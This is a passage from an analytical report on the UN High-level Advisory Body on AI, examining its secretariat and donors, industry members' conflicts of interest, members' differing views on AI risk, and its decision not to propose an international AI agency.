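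The secretariat was in the Envoy's office. The project document for its funding, the Digital Cooperation Fund's *Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), lists duties beyond logistics, including research, meeting agendas, report drafting, opinion articles and speeches. Up to $63,317 was allotted for support in drafting the interim report, including consultants. The Envoy's office had to clear all communications about the Advisory Body's work unless otherwise agreed in writing. The research lead, Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, came from United Nations University.

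Amandeep Singh Gill thus ran the office that prepared the drafts and also belonged to the group that approved them. It is not unusual for a secretary to have a seat, but Gill had an institutional interest in one of the recommendations. The final report recommended a new AI office in the UN Secretariat, and states then asked for a digital office that would build on Gill's own. That he had this interest is an inference from the documents, not a named critic's accusation. The final report also gives independent reasons for the office, chiefly that it would cost less than supporting each initiative separately.

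In a general defence at Davos, Guterres said that he had given the members no instructions about what the UN wanted, and that the UN had "no power and no money" and therefore no interests of its own to protect. Manyika confirmed that the only instruction was to be independent, ambitious and bold. The claim that the UN had no interests to protect is less convincing, because an organisation with little money has an obvious interest in gaining a new office.

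### The donors

Under its terms of reference, the Advisory Body depended on donors rather than the UN's regular budget. Before the launch, the United Nations appealed publicly for contributors. The final report acknowledges financial and in-kind support from 14 of them, and the Digital Cooperation Fund lists 12 donors. The two lists partly overlap.

| Where the donor is named | Donors |
|---|---|
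| Final report and fund | Czech Republic, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Switzerland, United Arab Emirates, Omidyar Network |
| Final report only | European Union, Japan, United Kingdom, International Organisation of La Francophonie |
| Fund only | Co-Develop, Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation |

The fund's donors had committed $8.2 million by April 2025, but this money also paid for other projects, including one on safeguards for digital public infrastructure. The Advisory Body's first budget was $357,581, about three quarters of it for members' travel to the New York meeting.

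No technology company appears on either list. Omidyar Network comes closest, since its money originally came from the founder of eBay. As far as the published donors show, industry did not pay for the Advisory Body.

Four of the nine members from the government sector held posts in donor countries: Germany, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Two of the three in-person meetings took place in donor countries. Other states could comment at open briefings, but under the project document, donors would also have their own advisory group, which would meet every quarter to receive updates and give "strategic and technical advice". None of this shows that anyone bought a seat, and the earliest commitments recorded by the fund date from November 2023, after Guterres had named the members.

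The Digital Cooperation Fund listed ten risks in its project document and gave the highest rating to reputational damage from donors whose values conflicted with the UN's. It relied on vetting to prevent this. None of the ten risks concerned the members' own interests.

### The dispute over industry members

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony each had an executive on the Advisory Body, which was considering how to govern systems that these companies build or sell. Reporters had raised conflicts of interest before the launch, and civil society groups later raised a similar concern about the Scientific Panel. In ARTICLE 19's *Written Follow-Up from 2 April 2025 UN Stakeholder Consultation* (2025), seven organisations and three academics and policy specialists asked for strong safeguards against "corporate capture" and state dominance, including continuing disclosure of interests. The letter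 was about the Panel, but its argument applies more strongly to the Advisory Body because an executive was co-chair.

Hiroaki Kitano of Sony replied at Davos that the members spoke as independent experts and not for their organisations. Serving in a personal capacity has practical value, since Google could not instruct Manyika as a government instructs a delegate and was not bound by what he signed. But it does not change who pays a member's salary, or whether the member owns shares in a company that new rules would affect.

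The choice of Artigas suggests another reply, that a regulator balanced the executive. This was a good argument in November 2023, when she was negotiating one of the most demanding AI laws in the world. It weakened after December, although her experience of the negotiations remained useful. She also had her own stake while in office, since any global framework might have supported the European law or competed with it.

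The best reply is that executives have knowledge the body needed. In their joint article, Artigas and Manyika argued that governance has to be rooted in technical expertise as well as global perspectives. The final report describes an imbalance of information between companies with expensive AI laboratories and the rest of the world. Academics such as Andreas Krause could explain machine learning, but people inside the companies knew more about unreleased systems and which rules a developer could follow. This justifies giving executives seats, or at least hearing them as witnesses. It is a much weaker reason to make one of them co-chair, because that job mainly requires setting priorities and finding compromises.

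The final report doesn't show how much influence the executives had. It calls for greater accountability, but none of its seven recommendations would impose a binding duty on a company, and it advises against creating an international agency for now. Industry might well have wanted that outcome, but so might many governments, and the Advisory Body itself cited the practical difficulty of building large institutions. Moreover, Schaake, who did not work for a technology company, said at Davos that she had urged the group to be modest about proposing institutions too early.

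Google's presence at the UN that September added to the appearance of closeness. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced a $120 million fund for AI education and training at a Summit of the Future event convened by the Envoy's office. The fund was Google's own programme, not a contribution to the Advisory Body, though it addressed the same skills shortage as the body's recommendations.

The members wrote in their interim report that international governance efforts should earn trust by "preventing conflicts of interest", but their terms of reference, unlike the Scientific Panel's, contained no disclosure rule. Such a rule would have covered more than the four executives. Krause had co-founded an AI company, and Jaan Tallinn and Sharad Sharma invested in start-ups. The UN first listed Rajani under Hugging Face and later, on its members page, as the founder of an AI company, a change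 that a single declaration at the start would have missed.

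## What individual members brought

The members had very different concerns about AI. Some had warned that it could wipe out humanity, while others had worked for years on discrimination, training data or the political power of technology companies.

### Tallinn, Zeng and Murati on catastrophic risk

Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped found Skype, has put much of his money into reducing threats to humanity's survival. He co-founded the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute. In March 2023 he signed the institute's open letter, which asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He has also invested in such laboratories, and led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. The UN's biography of him mentions his past role at DeepMind but not Anthropic. In 2025 he was still financing AI safety groups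 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, works on long-term AI risk and more everyday questions of AI ethics. He helped draft the Beijing AI Principles of 2019, which encouraged research on the risks of superintelligence, usually defined as AI that far exceeds human abilities. In July 2023 he told the UN Security Council that humans must keep the final decision on using nuclear weapons, and that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the near and long term. He has since become dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

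Mira Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer, in charge of its research, product and safety teams. In an interview with TIME in February 2023, she said it was not too early for regulators to get involved, and that a company like hers needed much more outside input. On 25 September 2024, six days after the final report came out, she announced that she was leaving OpenAI. In 2025 she launched her own company, Thinking Machines Lab, whose first product helps customers adapt open-weight models, which anyone can download.

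All three, along with James Manyika, signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of May 2023, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Concern about catastrophe was therefore not a fringe view on the Advisory Body, and company executives and other members shared it.

### Nelson and Birhane on rights and present harms

Alondra Nelson, a sociologist, was acting director of the White House science office for much of 2022, while it was preparing the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The office published the Blueprint that October, just after a new director took over. The Blueprint has five principles: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative. It was not binding, and most of it concerned decisions that automated systems already made about people's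 jobs, housing, credit and health care. Nelson is a professor at the Institute for Advanced Study. In May 2025 she resigned from the board that oversees the US National Science Foundation, objecting to the influence of Elon Musk's government efficiency team over the foundation's grants.

Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist, examines AI training data. In 2021 she and two colleagues audited LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images from the web, and found pornography, depictions of rape and racist stereotypes. A second audit in 2023 found that the rate of hateful content was nearly 12 percent higher in a larger collection from the same source than in LAION-400M. This was evidence against the common assumption that more data would dilute the bad material. Since late 2024 Birhane has led the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin.

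Nelson and Birhane start from harms that investigators can document in existing systems. Tallinn is mainly concerned about systems that nobody has built yet, so evidence of past damage can't settle whether his concern is justified. The two approaches can also favour different measures, with audits and legal rights for present harms and limits on the most powerful systems for future ones.

### Schaake and Bremmer on the power of companies

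Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, published *The Tech Coup* in September 2024, the same month as the final report. In it she argues that technology companies have taken over functions that belong to governments, without the accountability that democracies demand of public officials. She later helped lead the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025.

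Ian Bremmer, the president of the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, treats large technology companies as powers comparable to states. In August 2023, two months before he joined the Advisory Body, he and Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the start-up Inflection AI, published a plan for AI governance in *Foreign Affairs*. They proposed a scientific body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, an arrangement between the United States and China to avoid an arms race, and a board modelled on the Financial Stability Board. In 2025 he wrote another essay for the magazine, on how corporate and state power were merging.

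Bremmer and Schaake were much milder when they wrote together as rapporteurs. In a joint article in the Taipei Times (2024), they call AI "the rare transnational issue with positive-sum solutions", unlike climate change, where powerful interests stand to lose. They write that if AI is shared safely and respects international law and fundamental freedoms, it should not threaten the existence of incumbent governments and companies. This is hard to reconcile with *The Tech Coup*, since companies that have taken over public functions would have to give some of them up. As with the co-chairs' article, the most likely explanation is that the two were speaking for the body's 39 members.

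### What members said about the deliberations

The fullest first-hand account is the UN's published transcript of the January 2024 Davos briefing, where a *Financial Times* reporter asked what the members had disagreed about. Schaake, who had urged the group not to rush, said some members had wanted to propose an institution in the interim report because they feared nobody would care about the report without one. Hiroaki Kitano of Sony described more learning than disagreement. The group would settle on an approach, and then someone would raise a point he hadn't considered. Bremmer said the basic principles had caused no dispute because they were already in UN texts.

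A reporter from Politico asked whether countries such as China would play a constructive role. Guterres, who had only met the group twice, replied that the two Chinese members had been "very active" and that nobody had politicised the discussion. Manyika agreed and said the debates followed people's expertise in areas such as safety, trade or the workforce. These accounts are probably accurate, but the members were speaking alongside Guterres, who had appointed them, so they had little reason to air a serious quarrel. Most of the work on the final report was also still to come.

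In February 2024, some members spoke on a panel in Dubai, which TIME covered in *How a New U.N. Advisory Group Wants to Transform AI Governance*. Philip Thigo, an adviser to the Kenyan government, said the UN was the only multilateral system that gave countries in the Global South an opportunity. Artigas took a stronger position than any of her colleagues, saying, "Whatever we do must be binding, otherwise it makes no sense."

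Members published several opinion articles after the final report. Slides from the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI list four, including one by Haksoo Ko in South Korea's *Chosun Ilbo* and one by Anna Christmann in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, whose headline presents it as the experience of the only German member. In *AI development is being hijacked by Big Tech and rich nations*, Nazneen Rajani (2024) writes that members interviewed experts from start-ups and smaller companies about their problems with training data. She writes that the interviews underlined the need for a neutral international body such as the UN. Neither Rajani nor the two rapporteurs mention any disagreement among the members.

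### Passages that fit particular members

The final report expresses views similar to those that most of these seven people are known to hold. The table matches some of its passages with the members they fit best and gives another possible origin for each passage.

| Passage in the final report | Members it fits | Another possible origin |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of uncontrollable AI or "superintelligence" as reasons to consider an agency | Tallinn, Zeng | People consulted who feared extinction |
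| Risks sorted by who is vulnerable to them | Nelson, Birhane | The working group on risks |
| Common standards on the origin of training data | Birhane, Rajani | Interviews with start-ups |
| Warnings about wealth and decisions concentrated in a few companies | Schaake, Bremmer | The expert survey, in which 74 percent were worried about this |
| AI trained on a person's own data as a turning point for human beings | Bremmer | The session on AI's impact on society |
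| Support for a treaty on autonomous weapons | Zeng, Viveros | Guterres's existing call for one |

Of the members' public remarks, Bremmer's most closely match the final report. At Davos he said his biggest fear was that AI systems trained on individuals' data would stay on all the time and change people far more than social media had. The final report attributes much the same worry to "some Advisory Body members", an unusual sign that not all members shared a view. Bremmer was probably one of them.

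Rajani's interviews offer a more direct link, because a member describes both the research and the recommendation on data. Rajani says the recommendations include ways to compensate the creators of data, but the data recommendation contains no such mechanism. The closest wording is a reference to "fair compensation to data subjects" in the accompanying explanation.

Other members made similar points about companies. Virginia Dignum, for instance, warned that a few companies and countries control the development of AI (Olsson, 2024, *Umeå researcher in new UN report on AI*). The Advisory Body also described a mismatch between the private sector's dominance in AI and an international system built around states, which is close to what Bremmer has long argued.

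Little in the report looks like a frontier developer's agenda. The members described two possible futures, one with ever larger models from fewer corporations and the other with many small and medium-sized models that work together. They wrote that their recommendations were meant to make the second more likely. Murati's presence did not keep this preference out of the text, even though OpenAI's business in 2024 depended on building ever larger models.

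On the whole, the body's treatment of risk is closer to the views of Nelson and Birhane than to Tallinn's. The members called a complete list of AI risks "a fool's errand" and asked instead who was at risk, where, and who should be accountable. They grouped risks into those affecting individuals, politics and society, the economy, and the environment. Their examples range from predictive policing to water use, but include neither human extinction nor loss of control over an AI system. The 348 experts surveyed had similar priorities. Of 14 areas of possible harm, only unintended actions by autonomous AI and unintended interactions between AI systems worried fewer than half of them. But the survey covered only the following 18 months, which leaves out most of what Tallinn worries about.

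### What "a majority consensus" means

The members opened the final report with a disclaimer that the text "represents a majority consensus" and that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". They also affirmed their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with its findings, where "unilateral" is almost certainly a slip for "unanimous".

The phrase "majority consensus" is odd, because consensus at the UN normally means that nobody objects strongly enough to ask for a vote. The members did not publish a vote, and none of the seven annexes is a list of reservations, so outsiders can't tell whether a given sentence had the support of all 39 members or a bare majority of 20. The report lists all 39 members, which suggests that nobody objected to the text strongly enough to withdraw.

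The disclaimer let people with incompatible priorities put their names to one document. It also means readers can't assume that Birhane agreed with the passage on superintelligence or that Murati agreed with the warnings about corporate power.

In their conclusion, the members admitted to one general hesitation, over whether to be pragmatic or to "aim high with lofty ambition", and wrote that they had resolved to do both. The question of a new agency is the clearest test of whether they did.

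### The case of an international AI agency

The terms of reference invited detailed recommendations on the "functions, form, and timelines" of a new agency. Guterres had also said in 2023 that he would react favourably to one and suggested the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model, according to ABC News' *UN experts urge United Nations to lay foundations for global governance*. The members still decided against one. This is good evidence that they were independent of Guterres, who appointed them, and it answers part of the earlier complaint that their terms prejudged the result.

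Their reasons were mostly political. Their consultations had shown that the case for an agency with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement "has not been made thus far", and that states had little interest in an expensive new organisation. They wanted proposals that were realistic within a year. They also doubted the comparison with nuclear energy. Nuclear weapons are expensive to build and hard to hide, and states control much of the material. None of this is true of AI, whose most powerful capabilities are spread across companies and countries.

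The members did not drop the subject, though. In paragraphs 205 to 210 they described when an agency might become necessary and what it could do:

- **Triggers.** States might consider an agency if someone was about to develop AI that humans could not control or contain, if systems were in use that nobody could trace to a person, company or state, or if AI showed signs of "superintelligence". The members added that no system of the time did.
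- **Functions.** An agency could set safety standards, monitor systems that might threaten international peace or human rights, investigate incidents, verify that states and others kept their obligations, coordinate emergency responses and promote peaceful uses.
- **First step.** For now, experts should keep watch. The scientific panel could commission research on the question, and the policy dialogue could become a place to share information about incidents.

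This answers part of what the terms of reference asked for. It covers functions in some detail and form mainly through comparisons with other organisations. It gives vague triggers instead of a timeline. The members proposed no test for superintelligence and did not say who would decide that a system had become uncontrollable. They conceded that, because AI is fast and opaque, any response might come too late if states waited for a threat to emerge. They proposed continued monitoring to address this, but a panel of experts can't force a company to reveal what it is building.

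The passage could have come from Tallinn, Zeng, Murati, Manyika, someone else in the group, or someone outside it. The triggers fit Tallinn and Zeng best, given their long interest in superintelligence and loss of control. But all four had signed the same statement on extinction, and the Advisory Body cited that statement when it described people it had met in its consultations.

The decision to wait fits Schaake's plea for modesty at the interim stage, and Artigas's later comments even better. At a conference in November 2024, she argued that existing law already covers many of the issues, citing the Geneva Convention for defence and the World Intellectual Property Organization for intellectual property. *This United Nations AI official explains why she doesn't want an international agency* (Burleigh, 2024) also reports her view that a new body would require a huge reorganisation. This doesn't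 strictly contradict her insistence in Dubai on binding results, because treaties can bind states without a new agency. But the only clear calls for new binding rules are outside the seven recommendations, in boxes on autonomous weapons and deepfakes.

The known positions of the company executives don't suggest that they blocked an agency. In May 2023, three of OpenAI's leaders, though not Murati, wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, with the power to inspect systems. Bremmer, who did not work for a technology company, had favoured looser arrangements, such as a board modelled on financial regulation. In their published accounts, the members do not identify who argued for or against an agency, so a match between a person's views and a paragraph can't show who wrote it or who stopped a stronger version.

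At the launch, Gill said the members thought an agency was unnecessary for now, "but it's not saying that we would never need something like that".

Global Partners Digital (GPD), a human rights organisation, supported the members throughout the year but found their final report less ambitious than the interim one. GPD's *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024) compares the report to a "plug-in" and argues that the members abandoned their principle of deciding on functions before institutions and settled for filling gaps between existing initiatives. The criticism is fair for the seven recommendations, most of which are for new bodies or mechanisms. It applies less to the pages on an agency, where the members did put functions first.

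Since then, states have disagreed openly about how far global governance should go. In July 2025 China became the first major power to formally propose a dedicated international institution for AI, according to the Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law. By contrast, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI at the UN, as recorded in CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power Shifts*. An agency with inspection powers would need both countries' cooperation, since most of the leading developers are in one or the other. The members were therefore right about how little states were ready to accept, whether or not they should have let that limit their proposals.
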